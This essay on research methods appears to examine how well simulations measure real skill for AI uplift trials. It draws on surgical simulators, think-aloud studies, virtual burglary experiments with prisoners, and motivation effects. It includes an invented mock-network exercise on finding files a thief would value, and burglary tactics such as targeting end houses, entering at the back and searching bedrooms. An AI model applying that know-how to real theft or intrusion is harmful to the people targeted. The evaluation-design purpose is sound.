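Våpenstad and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chmarra and others, who had people perform three tasks in a training box either before or after using a simulator that gave no sense of touch. Using the simulator first made people worse at one task, which required pulling and pushing. Both experiments suggest that a false sense of force can be harmful, but neither tested people on patients.

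*The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* describes a trial in which students who practiced inserting a drip on a virtual simulator succeeded less often at real insertions than students who practiced on mannequins. The simulator was therefore less useful than a mannequin, but it may still have been better than no practice.

Other simulators have improved later performance. In *Validation of a synthetic lumbar spinal endoscopy simulator*, 20 trained students completed a test in 61 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for 20 untrained students. The trained students also needed less help from the supervising surgeon. The literature review *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence* includes randomized trials in which virtual-reality training reduced surgeons' errors with real patients. Negative transfer therefore seems to depend on the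 simulator and the skill.

The evidence that exam habits reach real work is mostly anecdotal. One student interviewed by Witheridge and colleagues recalled using her "tick-box" way of asking questions on her first visit to a general practice. She felt she was overwhelming a real patient with questions and might offend them, so she tried to stop. Exam habits can therefore carry over, but a person may also notice and correct them. To measure the effect on care, researchers would have to compare how students with different exam training treat similar patients.

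### Checking an invented security exercise

Suppose researchers build a mock company network for an uplift trial and ask volunteers to find the ten files that a thief would value most. The researchers want to measure how well people can work out which files matter to a company and where it would keep them. But they added all ten files on the same afternoon, after finishing the rest of the network, so anyone who sorts the files by date can find them without knowing anything about the company.

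One check is to change the surface of the task while keeping the skill. The researchers could randomly assign half of each group to a version with a different company name and realistic file dates. These are invented averages for the number of valuable files found:

| Version | With AI | Without AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Realistic dates | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

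Most of the apparent uplift has disappeared, perhaps because the AI system had suggested sorting by date. The new version might also be harder for some other reason. To find out, the researchers could ask experts to find the files in both versions without looking at the dates. If the experts did equally well in each, the date shortcut would be the likely explanation.

Surgical researchers use a similar check to separate skill from familiarity with a case. *The effect of anatomical variation on learning and cognitive load* describes a trial in which people practiced 12 simulated ear operations, either on varied anatomies or on the same one every time. Both groups then operated on two anatomies they had never seen.

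The researchers could also vary the scoring rule. They could tell some volunteers that each valuable file earns a point, and others that worthless files lose points and that they must explain each choice. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* similarly recommends requiring OSCE candidates to justify their diagnosis and giving the actor only some of the expected symptoms. A volunteer who had only sorted by date would struggle to explain her choices, although an AI system might write a convincing explanation for her. Hiding the rule completely would be less useful, because volunteers would try to guess it, as the medical students did.

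A transfer task would show whether the skill works elsewhere. The researchers could give the practiced volunteers a second network, built by other people, in which valuable files had accumulated over months. They would also need newcomers who had never seen the first network, for comparison. If the practiced volunteers did no better than the newcomers, they had probably learned little except the shortcut. If they did worse, perhaps because they wasted time sorting by date, that would be negative transfer.

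Finally, the researchers should look for scores that rise without better outcomes. *A virtual reality simulator for training the surgical reduction* describes an elbow-fracture simulator whose users raised their average score from 598 to 901 between two cases. The measure of how well they realigned the bone rose only from 92.4 to 94.5. They had mainly become faster, and most had stopped using hints that reduced their score. The two cases were different, so the comparison is rough. In the security exercise, the researchers could ask volunteers to name the company's most valuable secret. If the number of files found doubled from one session to the next but no more volunteers could name the secret, the volunteers were probably collecting files without understanding them.

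These checks work only if volunteers do not share what they find. At Y-12, guards reportedly told each other the order of the remaining attacks after the first scenario. The researchers could test everyone at the same time, or give later volunteers a different version of the test. Activity logs would help identify who had sorted the files by date. Researchers can also use them to check whether security testers using AI acted outside the permitted scope.

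Before removing the shortcut, the researchers should also check whether real companies leave similar clues. A thief would have no reason to ignore revealing dates just because the exercise's designers had not thought of them. If such clues are common, an AI system that points them out provides real uplift, and the version with realistic dates should include them as often as real networks do.

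## Think-aloud studies of how examinees reason

In the invented security exercise, a volunteer who sorts files by date may be exploiting a flaw in the exercise or reasoning as a thief would. Her score is the same either way. If researchers ask her to think aloud, they may learn whether she is thinking about the company or about the people who built the exercise. But she may leave out the most revealing thoughts, and being asked to think aloud can change how she works.

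### Four ways to collect people's thoughts

In a concurrent think-aloud, people say what they are thinking while they do a task. Criminologists have used this method with burglars. In a retrospective think-aloud, people work in silence and afterward report what they remember thinking. Stimulated recall adds something to help them remember, such as the videos of their own consultations that medical students watched in Witheridge's study. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people how they understood a question and why they chose their answer.

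In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) propose a theory of which thoughts people can report without changing them. They argue that people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is briefly available in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 45 by 17 in her head may say "315" after multiplying 45 by 7. She already has the number in words, so saying it should change nothing. Someone picturing a puzzle piece must first put the image into words, which may slow her down but should not change her method.

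If a researcher asks a participant to explain why she moved a piece, rather than just say what she is thinking, she may have to work out a reason she had not considered, and this can affect her next move. Asking her to report only one kind of thought can also interfere with her reasoning, because she has to keep checking whether each thought qualifies. An instruction to mention any thought about the simulation could therefore keep the simulation on her mind.

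People cannot report everything that guides their behavior. With practice, they stop noticing the steps of a skill, so an expert may have less to say than a novice. People also tend to say little about how they move their hands, which would limit concurrent reports from a laboratory. Retrospective reports work best immediately after a short task. If researchers wait until the end of a long session to ask "How did you do these tasks?", people may offer a theory about themselves instead of a memory.

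### Whether thinking aloud changes performance

Early experiments mostly fit this theory. In one that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while solving problems about patterns and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer. In another, people solved a puzzle by moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version.

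Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in a meta-analysis, with about 3,500 participants according to *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening*. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that performance did not change when people only said what they were thinking, but improved when researchers also asked for more, such as an explanation. In one exception, older adults who only thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on a reasoning test, while younger adults gained nothing.

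Thinking aloud can also have opposite effects on different tasks, which an average can hide. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, each under a different condition. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Across all four tasks, the effect on accuracy was not significant. Only six students did each task in each of the main conditions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

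Ericsson and Simon's theory could explain why thinking aloud affected the addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, but not why it affected the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have taken more care over the gambles because someone was listening. They recommend always including a silent group to check whether thinking aloud has changed performance. An uplift trial would need silent volunteers both with and without AI. People using a chatbot already put many of their thoughts into words, so thinking aloud might help the unassisted group more and lower the uplift ratio.

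In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) compared people who thought aloud with a group that worked silently. They gave 99 people on a university campus ten trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. (The tempting answer is first, but the correct one is second.) They detected no effect of thinking aloud on scores, but with about 50 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

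### What examinees say about their answers

Situational judgment tests describe a workplace or everyday problem and ask people to judge possible responses. Wolcott, Lobczowski and colleagues (2020), in *Situational judgment test validity*, gave 15 pharmacy students and 15 pharmacists a 12-question test of empathy. Participants thought aloud as they ranked the responses to each problem, and if they were silent for more than five seconds, the interviewer said only "keep talking." Each participant then had a cognitive interview about eight of the questions.

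Participants often filled gaps in the scenarios with their own assumptions, including about what was at stake. In one scenario, a parent of sick children asks to cut in line at a store. According to the text, agreeing will definitely make the participant late for a presentation, but one student assumed that it probably "wouldn't make you late". Examinees may therefore not take a downside into account even when the scenario states it.

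Participants were also supposed to imagine that the test would help decide who entered a health professions program, but most said they forgot. Those who remembered said they struggled to separate what they should do from what an assessor would expect. Volunteers asked to imagine being attackers might forget just as easily, in which case the instruction would do little to make their choices more realistic.

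Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, used written reasons instead of speech, which let them include 209 medical students. A script concordance test describes a patient, adds a new fact, and asks how much more or less likely or appropriate this makes a diagnosis, test or treatment. Students earn full credit for the answer most common among a panel of experts, and partial credit for an answer that fewer experts chose. Wan and colleagues asked students to write down their reasoning before choosing an answer, then compared it with the experts' reasoning:

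| Credit earned | Responses | Reasoning matched the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | 696 (99.4%) |
| None | 315 | 312 (99.0%) |

For responses that earned credit, a match means that the reasoning was correct, and for the others it means that the reasoning was faulty.

These rates may be too favorable. One researcher did all the coding and probably knew which answers were right, because the categories combined the reasoning with the credit earned. Writing a justification first may also have made students reason more carefully than in an ordinary exam. And the counts are hard to reconcile with one of the paper's examples. Wan and colleagues write that "a significant number" of students lost credit on one question because they assumed a patient's stomach pain had persisted or come back. But they list only three responses in the whole study that combined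 correct reasoning with an answer no expert had chosen. The written reasons were still useful, because they led the researchers to rewrite that question.

Byrd and colleagues found a looser connection between scores and reasoning. The usual interpretation of their test is that people who answer correctly have reconsidered their first thought, and people who give the tempting wrong answer have not. In the campus study and an online study of another 102 people, 19% to 31% of responses did not fit this interpretation. Some people answered correctly right away, and others thought hard and still answered incorrectly.

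Schreurs, Vullers and colleagues (2025), in *Talk It Out*, compared concurrent and retrospective reports on a verbal test used for high-stakes selection. Five biomedical students thought aloud during the test and five reported their thoughts afterward. The concurrent group gave longer, less fragmented accounts and explained their reasoning more clearly. They also scored higher. Thinking aloud may have helped them, or, with only five students in each group, they may have been stronger students by chance.

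Retrospective reports can also contain thoughts that people never had. When Russo's students reported on the addition task while looking at the problem again, they described an average of 13.3 thoughts, compared with 10.1 for students who had thought aloud. Some students were probably working out what they must have done. Stimulated recall has the same risk. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) reports that people recalled the most when they watched a replay of their own eye movements, but these longer accounts may not be more accurate. For laboratory work, where people have trouble describing their movements as they make them, video of each session may still be the best available prompt.

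### Coding remarks about the simulation

Researchers need rules for recognizing remarks that reveal awareness of a simulation before they can count them. Byrd and colleagues recorded a similar kind of remark, in which people mentioned having seen the test before. One participant had seen the questions on TikTok. Raters agreed well about such remarks, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether people had reconsidered an answer (0.59) or given a reason for one (0.43). Coders of an uplift trial should therefore rely as far as possible on what volunteers say outright.

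A scheme for such a trial could have five codes:

| Code | The volunteer says or implies that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal | The task, materials or people are not real | "It's only a pretend company." |
| Protected | Someone will prevent harm | "They would not let this go wrong." |
| Scored | Something will earn or lose points | "I don't think they mark this part." |
| Designed | The researchers arranged something on purpose | "They must have left this here for us." |
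| Different | She would act differently in reality | "I'd have stopped by now if this were real." |

A remark can have more than one code. Coders should also record whether a question prompted the remark and whether the volunteer connected it to a choice. If a volunteer says "They would not let this go wrong," coders learn what she believes. If she adds "so I'll skip the check," they also learn how the belief affected her.

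Suppose a volunteer makes these eight remarks while searching the mock company's network, and two coders classify them independently:

| Remark | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Finance. They'd have put the good stuff in here." | None | Designed |
| 2. "Oh, a security warning." | None | None |
| 3. "It's fine, they would not let this go wrong." | Protected | Protected |
| 4. "I'll just open all of these." | None | None |
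| 5. "Nobody's going to come looking." | Unreal | None |
| 6. "Payroll, contracts, these look important." | None | None |
| 7. "That's six, so four more for full marks." | Scored | Scored |
| 8. "This one won't open. Next." | None | None |

In the first remark, Coder A takes "they" to mean the company's staff, and Coder B takes it to mean the researchers. In the fifth, Coder A thinks the volunteer means that the network has no real guards, while Coder B thinks she is reasoning like a thief who expects the company to be careless. Both coders find three remarks that show awareness, so anyone comparing only their totals would miss the disagreement.

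They agree on whether a remark shows awareness in six of the eight cases, or 75%. Each coder marks three of the eight, so chance alone would produce agreement about 53% of the time (3/8 × 3/8 + 5/8 × 5/8). Then:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

The coders could add an "unclear" code for remarks like the first, as Byrd's raters did, and practice on a trial transcript before coding the real ones. Wolcott and colleagues' two coders practiced this way, then agreed on 80.2% of the first batch of interviews. Agreement rose to 97.7% in the next batch, but there one researcher checked the other's codes instead of coding independently, so the increase does not show that the scheme had become more reliable.

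Coders should also work without knowing how well each volunteer did. A coder who knows that a volunteer failed may be more likely to interpret "It's fine" as carelessness. It would be harder to hide from coders whether a volunteer had AI access, because she might mention the chatbot.

### What volunteers may leave unsaid

Small samples can show that some people have a certain thought, but not how common it is. If one volunteer in ten believes that the researchers would prevent any harm, a study of ten people has about a 35% chance of including nobody who believes it. With 30 people, the chance falls to about 4%. Larger studies take a lot of time, because someone has to transcribe and code every session.

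A volunteer's silence is hard to interpret. Ericsson and Simon report that people tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding, which may be just when she is deciding whether to take a risk. She may also be silent because she is doing something routine. She may never mention the simulation because she takes it for granted, and knowing about it could make her less careful even if she doesn't think of it each time she makes a choice. A transcript with no remarks about the simulation is therefore weak evidence that she had forgotten about it.

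Volunteers may also hide attempts to game the scoring. Russo and colleagues suggest that people whose thinking is being observed may behave more as they believe the experimenter wants. A volunteer who knows that a shortcut defeats the purpose of the study could avoid it while thinking aloud, or use it without saying so. Wolcott's participants rarely described tailoring their answers to an assessor, perhaps because nothing depended on the test or because they did not want to admit doing so. Anonymous written accounts after the trial might be more candid, but volunteers would have had more time to forget what they did or think of a better explanation.

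Direct questions can create the thoughts they are meant to detect. If an interviewer asks on the first day, "Did you remember that this was not real?", the volunteer may think about it for the rest of the trial. Volunteers can also say yes without having remembered anything, so Ericsson and Simon consider unprompted mentions stronger evidence. Researchers could ask neutral questions at fixed points, such as "What are you thinking now?", and save questions about the simulation for the end. In the cancer-screening study, participants read a leaflet with 66 small red dots and commented whenever they reached one. Fixed points prevent an interviewer from asking only when something interesting happens, but frequent interruptions would remind volunteers that someone is studying them.

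### Comparing reports with behavior

What people say while they work can match their behavior closely. Ericsson and Simon describe a card-sorting experiment in which people said where they would put each card, and did so on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting a card takes only a moment, and nobody had a reason to lie. In an uplift trial lasting several weeks, volunteers' remarks might match their actions less closely, so researchers should compare the remarks with screen recordings and other automatic records.

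In the invented transcript, the volunteer says that "they" would not let anything go wrong and then decides to open all the files. A recording could show whether she had been inspecting files before opening them. If she had inspected eight of the previous ten but inspected only two of the next ten, the change would support the idea that feeling protected made her less careful. The order matters because she spoke before she acted, whereas Milgram's volunteers reported their doubts afterward.

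Even so, she might have become less careful because she was tired or running out of time, and made the remark to justify a decision she had already made. The researchers could truthfully tell a randomly chosen half of the volunteers that nobody would step in if they damaged the mock network. If those volunteers inspected more files than the others and made fewer remarks about being protected, the belief that someone would step in would be a more likely cause of the carelessness.

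What volunteers say may also differ from what they do. A volunteer might say she is treating the network as real, yet open every file without inspecting it. She may be telling the researchers what she thinks they want to hear, or she may be just as careless in a real attack.

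## Burglars and students in virtual houses

Criminologists can compare experienced burglars with students or other members of the public by asking both groups to burgle the same virtual house. Prisons hold many experienced burglars, and some are willing to take part. Any difference between the groups gives some idea of what a study loses by relying on proxy participants. Researchers who run an uplift trial cannot make the equivalent comparison between their volunteers and people who have carried out a biological attack.

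### How a virtual burglary works

Much of this research belongs to a program that has collected data in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Virtual Burglary Project* page. Participants explore a virtual neighborhood on a laptop or through a headset. In some studies they only look for opportunities, while in others they choose a house, break in and take things. The researchers ask them to act as they would in real life. Software records their route, their choices and how long they spend in each place. Some headsets also record where they look.

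These records show what people did but not why. Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues therefore had 61 imprisoned burglars think aloud during a virtual burglary (*Getting Closer to the Action*, 2018). Sergiou, Gerstner and colleagues had 200 imprisoned burglars scout virtual neighborhoods in silence and comment on a recording right afterward, so talking could not interfere with the scouting (*Virtual reality-based retrospective think aloud (VR-RTA)*, 2024). But when a burglar stopped commenting, the researchers could ask why he had changed direction or stood still, and these questions may have led some burglars to invent reasons.

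### A real house and its copy on a laptop

An early study tested whether people burgle a simulated house as they would a real one. Nee, White and colleagues, in *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, recruited six former burglars, who had each committed several hundred burglaries, and six postgraduate students with no history of offending. Everyone burgled both a house that police normally used for interviews and a simple copy of it on a laptop. Half of each group started with the real house, where they wore a camera and touched the items they would steal. These are the medians:

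| | Real house: burglars | Real house: students | Laptop: burglars | Laptop: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in high-value areas | 58% | 20% | 44% | 37% |
| Items taken | 28.5 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Value of items | £4,875 | £3,945 | £4,120 | £3,477 |
| Minutes taken | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.25 |

In both versions, every burglar entered at the back and every student at the front. Nee and colleagues concluded that the simulation triggered almost identical behavior.

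The medians suggest a looser match between the real house and the laptop version. Burglars and students differed by 38 percentage points in the share of time they spent in high-value areas of the real house, but by only seven on the laptop. Burglars took fewer items than students in the real house and more on the laptop, although with six people in each group, this reversal could easily be due to chance. Nee and colleagues think the laptop version was so basic that it made the valuable items too obvious. If so, students needed less skill to find them, and a simulation with more clutter might have shown a larger difference between the groups.

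The burglary of the real house was also staged. The participants had signed consent forms, did not risk arrest and could not keep what they took. The study therefore shows how well a burglary simulated on a laptop can replace a staged one, but not how well either represents a real crime.

### Burglars, other prisoners and the public

*Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) compared much larger groups: 56 experienced burglars, 50 prisoners who had not committed burglary and 55 non-offenders. The researchers recruited the non-offenders through places such as job centers and community centers with food banks, so that the groups would be similar in age, income and occupation. Each person used a laptop to explore a row of five houses, then burgled one of them. The researchers told participants to take as long as they would in real life but to remember that someone might disturb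 them or the police might arrive.

| Average or share of group | Burglars | Other prisoners | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters covered before entering | 115 | 95 | 80 |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Minutes in the house | 8.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Volume of items (liters) | 258 | 321 | 351 |
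| Value of items | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |
| Discomfort (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The burglars explored more of the neighborhood in about the same time and were more likely to choose an end house, which is easier to enter and leave. They also took smaller goods than the non-offenders. The most valuable small items, a ring, a necklace and a passport, were in a jewelry box inside a filing cabinet. Fourteen or fifteen burglars found each item, compared with six to eight of the other prisoners and six non-offenders.

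Most of these differences are modest. Group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in the distance people covered before entering. The paper gives 43%, but its other figures imply that this is a misprint. It also reports a significant difference in how many people entered at the back, but the usual test on its counts gives a p-value of about 0.07. Nearly half of these burglars used the front door, so the perfect split between burglars and students in the earlier study did not recur.

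Judging by the average times, burglars favored the floor with most of the bedrooms hardly any more than the other two groups did. All three groups spent between 43% and 45% of their search there. This weakens one of the main claims in Nee and colleagues' paper, that burglars concentrated on that floor. They based the claim on the finding that only the burglars spent significantly more time there than on the ground floor.

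The non-offenders took the most valuable haul, partly because they chose large televisions and computers. The software counted anything left in the hallway as stolen, so participants didn't have to carry these items down the street unseen. This scoring artifact is like the one that favored novices on the wrist-surgery simulator. If the researchers had measured skill only by the value of the haul, they would have concluded that the burglars were slightly less skilled than the non-offenders.

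The other prisoners chose end houses about as often as the non-offenders did. This suggests that choosing an end house reflects knowledge of burglary more than a general willingness to commit crime.

Discomfort followed a different pattern. Both groups of prisoners were much less comfortable than the non-offenders, which Nee and colleagues take as a sign that the simulation recreated the context of the crime. But the other prisoners, who had no burglaries to remember, were almost as uncomfortable as the burglars. Committing a pretend crime in front of a researcher may simply be more awkward for someone serving a sentence.

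The way the researchers identified expert burglars could also have exaggerated the differences. Many experienced burglars have few burglary convictions, so besides official records, the researchers considered how knowledgeably people talked during and after the virtual burglary. Someone who claimed long experience but seemed ignorant was less likely to count as an expert.

### Neighbors and warning signs

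A burglar's response to the risk of being seen depends on how much he fears arrest, so it is closer to the question of motive. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020), 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 male students scouted a virtual Dutch neighborhood through a headset. "Guardian" is criminologists' term for a person whose presence can prevent a crime. For three-quarters of the participants, a resident came out of his house while talking on the phone. Depending on the version, the resident ignored the participant, watched him, or walked toward him and asked if he needed help.

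What the resident did made no significant difference, so this table combines the three versions. It gives average ratings on a five-point scale:

| | Burglars: no resident | Burglars: resident | Students: no resident | Students: resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting caught | 2.82 | 3.32 | 3.19 | 3.47 |
| Attractiveness for burglary | 3.55 | 3.11 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| Difficulty of burglary | 2.68 | 2.88 | 2.70 | 3.23 |
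| Would burgle there now | 2.77 | 2.81 | 3.05 | 2.77 |

Burglars who met a resident thought they were more likely to get caught and found the neighborhood less attractive. Students who met one thought the neighborhood would be harder to burgle. But despite the paper's title, meeting a resident did not significantly change either group's stated willingness to burgle, how far they walked, or how long they stayed. The evidence of deterrence comes from a few opinions rather than from behavior.

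Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues found no difference between burglars and students in their responses to the different kinds of resident. That is encouraging for studies that use students, but fewer than 50 people in each group saw no resident. With so few people, the study could reliably detect a difference between the groups' responses only if it was at least about 0.6 points, which is larger than the resident's effect on any rating in the table.

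*Assessing the deterrent effect of symbolic guardianship through neighbourhood watch signs* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2022) tested signs instead of people. The participants were probably the same as in the earlier paper, because their number, ages and past burglaries match. Some saw signs for a neighborhood watch group, some saw police signs addressed to burglars that read "We are watching you", and others saw both or neither. The participants scouted the neighborhood, then returned to pick the most attractive house to burgle.

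Neither watch signs nor police signs had a significant overall effect on which houses people chose. Burglars picked houses about 58 meters from an exit on average when watch signs were present and 71 meters when they were not, while students' choices did not change significantly. Police signs shortened scouting by about 10% in both groups. None of these effects remained significant when the researchers considered only people who had noticed the signs. Effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample, but if the signs worked by warning people, they should have had the most effect on those who noticed them.

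Burglars and students differed most in how much punishment they expected, but the paper contradicts itself about which group expected more, so this difference is not useful evidence about motive. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues also note that the question about punishment surprised the burglars, who often said that the neighborhood was irrelevant to their sentence.

Some differences between the groups may have nothing to do with burglary. The students were about ten years younger on average and had to imagine being burglars. Researchers can also easily interpret almost any difference as expertise. The British burglars covered more ground than non-offenders before choosing a house, which the researchers took as a sign of thorough scouting. The Dutch burglars covered less ground than students, 533 meters compared with 608, which the researchers took as a sign of quick decisions. Both explanations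 could be right, because the Dutch neighborhood was larger, but neither result is strong evidence of expertise if expertise could also explain the opposite result.

### Whether virtual burglaries resemble real ones

The simulations agree with much of what burglars say in interviews. In *Expert decision making in burglars*, 45 of 50 experienced burglars searched a house in a predictable way. A prisoner in the larger British study likewise said he would go upstairs first to look for jewelry. But the researchers based their predictions on such interviews, and burglars may present themselves as skilled professionals in a simulation, as they do in interviews. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve. The researchers point out that their burglars' average time in the house fits the "less than 15 minutes" reported in interviews, but the non-offenders' average fits it too.

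Crime records are a more independent check, and for the watch signs they do not match the simulation well. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues describe an earlier study of a Dutch city where burglaries fell by 40% after watch signs went up. The signs had small effects in virtual reality, perhaps because burglars there did not have to fear arrest. But the city had also publicized its program, which could have reduced burglary in other ways, and burglars may have got used to the signs since then.

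Participants can feel present at a virtual burglary without having any of a burglar's reasons for being there. Van Gelder (2023), in *Virtual Reality for Criminologists*, explains that presence is the illusion of being in a place, and that people can feel it without believing the place is real. Slater's participants similarly reacted to a woman they knew was virtual. In the larger British study, all three groups reported high presence, and non-offenders reported the most on average.

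Nobody in these studies could profit from a burglary or go to prison for one, but an imaginary risk can still affect behavior. Nee and colleagues describe an experiment by van Gelder and others in which students stole fewer items and left sooner when the simulated risk of arrest was higher. No one has shown that imaginary and real risks have effects of the same size, and researchers cannot test this by exposing burglars to a real chance of arrest.

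The burglars in prison studies also got caught, so they may be less skilled than those still at large. This matters less for a crime that people commit often. If each burglary carried a 5% chance of leading to prison, 92% of people who committed 50 burglaries would go to prison at least once. Many of the prisoners in these studies were also serving sentences for other crimes. But prisoners may differ from active burglars in their circumstances. Nee and colleagues note that burglars in studies of active offenders were more obviously using drugs, which could make them more desperate for money. For a rare crime such as a biological attack, the few people who get caught could differ much more from those who don't.

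### Skill, motive and what training can change

Burglars in a simulation have their usual skills but few of their usual motives. The Dutch prisoners received €5 for taking part, whatever they did in the virtual neighborhood, and the students received €7.50. Neither group faced the rewards or dangers of a real burglary, so comparing them reveals differences in skill better than differences in motive. Even if burglars and students respond alike to a virtual neighbor, they might respond differently to a real one.

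The skill seems to come at least partly from experience. *Study reveals older burglars outperform younger counterparts in virtual burglaries* (2023) reports that convicted burglars over 21 searched more efficiently than younger ones and showed more expertise in what they stole. Age alone could explain some of this, but differences between burglars and students could not, because both groups were burglars.

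Researchers could probably teach students part of this skill with a short lesson telling them to consider end houses, enter at the back, search the bedrooms early and take small valuables. Nee and colleagues propose something similar for homeowners, who could practice virtual burglaries to learn how a burglar would see their homes. The hardest part to teach would be the fast, automatic recognition that Nee and colleagues think develops through repeated burglaries. None of these studies tested such training. Researchers could test it by giving the lesson to a random half of the students, then comparing both halves with burglars in a neighborhood new to everyone.

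Training cannot give a student a burglar's need for money or fear of another sentence. Researchers could imitate these by paying students according to how much they steal and fining them if they are caught, but a small fine has the same weakness as a charge for crashing a simulated car. Emotions may also help keep people offending. *Expertise, emotion and specialization* (2020) notes that other researchers have called for closer study of how emotion and thinking interact when people start and continue committing crimes.

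Skill and motive can also affect each other. In *How environmental features and perceptions influence the perceived risks and rewards*, published in 2025, 160 imprisoned burglars explored a virtual neighborhood. The more proficient burglars thought they were less likely to get caught and were therefore more willing to break in. A lesson in burglary could make students bolder as well as more capable. An AI system might do the same to a would-be attacker by making an attempt seem more likely to succeed. An uplift trial would not detect this effect, because it assigns the task to everyone.

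Two studies from 2026 show how the choice of participants limits the conclusions. In *Dynamic defence* (2026), 125 students acted as burglars in a virtual neighborhood. Some saw lights that switched on and off automatically, blinds that closed on their own, or a smart-home camera. These devices changed how far and how long the students walked but did not deter them. The students may have been hard to deter because they had no arrest to fear, so the devices might still deter real burglars.

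In *It's better to be alone than in bad company*, Erber, Meenaghan and colleagues (2026) had students burgle the same virtual house, 61 of them alone and the others in 67 pairs. The pairs took longer and stole more in total, but less per person. Erber and colleagues suggest that pairs may be willing to take more risks. But the pairs may have stayed longer because they needed to coordinate, or because burgling a house with a partner was fun. The researchers recommend repeating the study with imprisoned offenders, which would show whether experienced burglars work together differently, but not how long a pair would stay if the owner might come home.

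Student volunteers may represent novice attackers better than they represent experienced burglars. Students in a burglary study lack the skill of the burglars they stand in for. In an uplift trial such as the one in Cambridge, the imagined attacker is also a beginner, so the volunteers' lack of laboratory experience is part of what makes them suitable. However, an attacker's motives are no easier to reproduce than a burglar's.

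## Expectations, motivation and hypothesis guessing in AI uplift trials

Volunteers in an uplift trial know whether they have an AI system, and most can guess what the researchers want to find out. This can change how hard they work and how they approach the task, and it may affect people with and without AI differently.

### Demand characteristics

In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), the psychologist Martin Orne argued that participants try to work out an experiment's purpose, and that many want to be "good subjects" who help science by behaving as the hypothesis predicts. He called the clues they use demand characteristics. These can come from the advertisement, the consent form, the equipment, or what other people have told them.

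Safety precautions can give participants clues about what researchers expect. In a 1964 experiment on sensory deprivation, Orne and Karl Scheibe had 20 men each spend four hours alone in the same room. Ten had first given a medical history, signed a release form and seen a "panic button". The other ten were told they were a control group. The first group showed more of the symptoms that people associated with sensory deprivation. Safety training and consent forms could similarly make an uplift trial seem more dangerous, or its AI system more powerful, than it is.

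A volunteer who is given a chatbot will probably assume that the researchers want to know how much it helps, but she may not know which answer they would prefer. If she thinks they want to expose a danger, she may try harder to succeed, but if she likes the product, she may not want to make it look dangerous.

Survey participants who guess the hypothesis can please the researcher by changing their answers. In a laboratory trial, the results depend on physical outcomes such as whether cells survive, so guessing the hypothesis can affect them only by changing how volunteers do the work, such as whether they repeat a failed step or ask the chatbot another question.

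### Knowing who has the AI system

A chatbot helps people by giving them answers to read, so researchers cannot hide it from them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that expectations may have biased its results and says that no placebo exists for an LLM.

Having the chatbot may encourage a volunteer to keep going after a failure, or lead her to trust it too much. Missing out on the chatbot can discourage some control participants, an effect methodologists call resentful demoralization. Others work harder to prove that they can manage without it, which is known as compensatory rivalry.

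Encouragement in the assisted group may be part of real uplift, but discouragement in the control group is harder to defend as realistic, because a real attacker who works without AI has not just been randomly denied access to it.

Researchers could measure this discouragement by adding a second control group that does not know about the AI group. They could truthfully invite these people to a study of how beginners learn laboratory skills from the internet. If the usual control group did worse than the second, discouragement would be a likely reason. The researchers would have to assign people to groups before asking for consent, and an ethics board would have to accept that the second group did not know about the rest of the trial.

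### How unequal effort changes the uplift ratio

Suppose that 10% of people would succeed without AI and 20% with it if everyone tried as hard as a real misuser. This table shows what a trial would find if the volunteers' effort changed their success rates:

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points |
| Success halves in both groups | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |
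| Success falls to 0.4 of its true rate without AI and 0.8 with AI | 4% | 16% | 4 | 12 points |
| Success falls to 0.8 of its true rate without AI and 0.4 with AI | 8% | 8% | 1 | 0 points |

If both groups reduce their effort equally, the ratio stays the same but the difference halves. If just the control group loses motivation, the ratio doubles to 4, while the difference rises only slightly. The results in the last row could occur if control participants tried to prove themselves and people with AI relied on it too much. The AI system would then appear useless even though it doubles the true success rate. Researchers should therefore report each group's success rate as well as the ratio.

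Uplift also becomes harder to detect when effort falls equally in both groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of finding the smallest effect that would matter for safety. By a standard calculation, that requires about 325 people per group if the success rates are 10% and 20%, but about 715 if lower effort halves those rates to 5% and 10%.

### Sham AI and hidden model names

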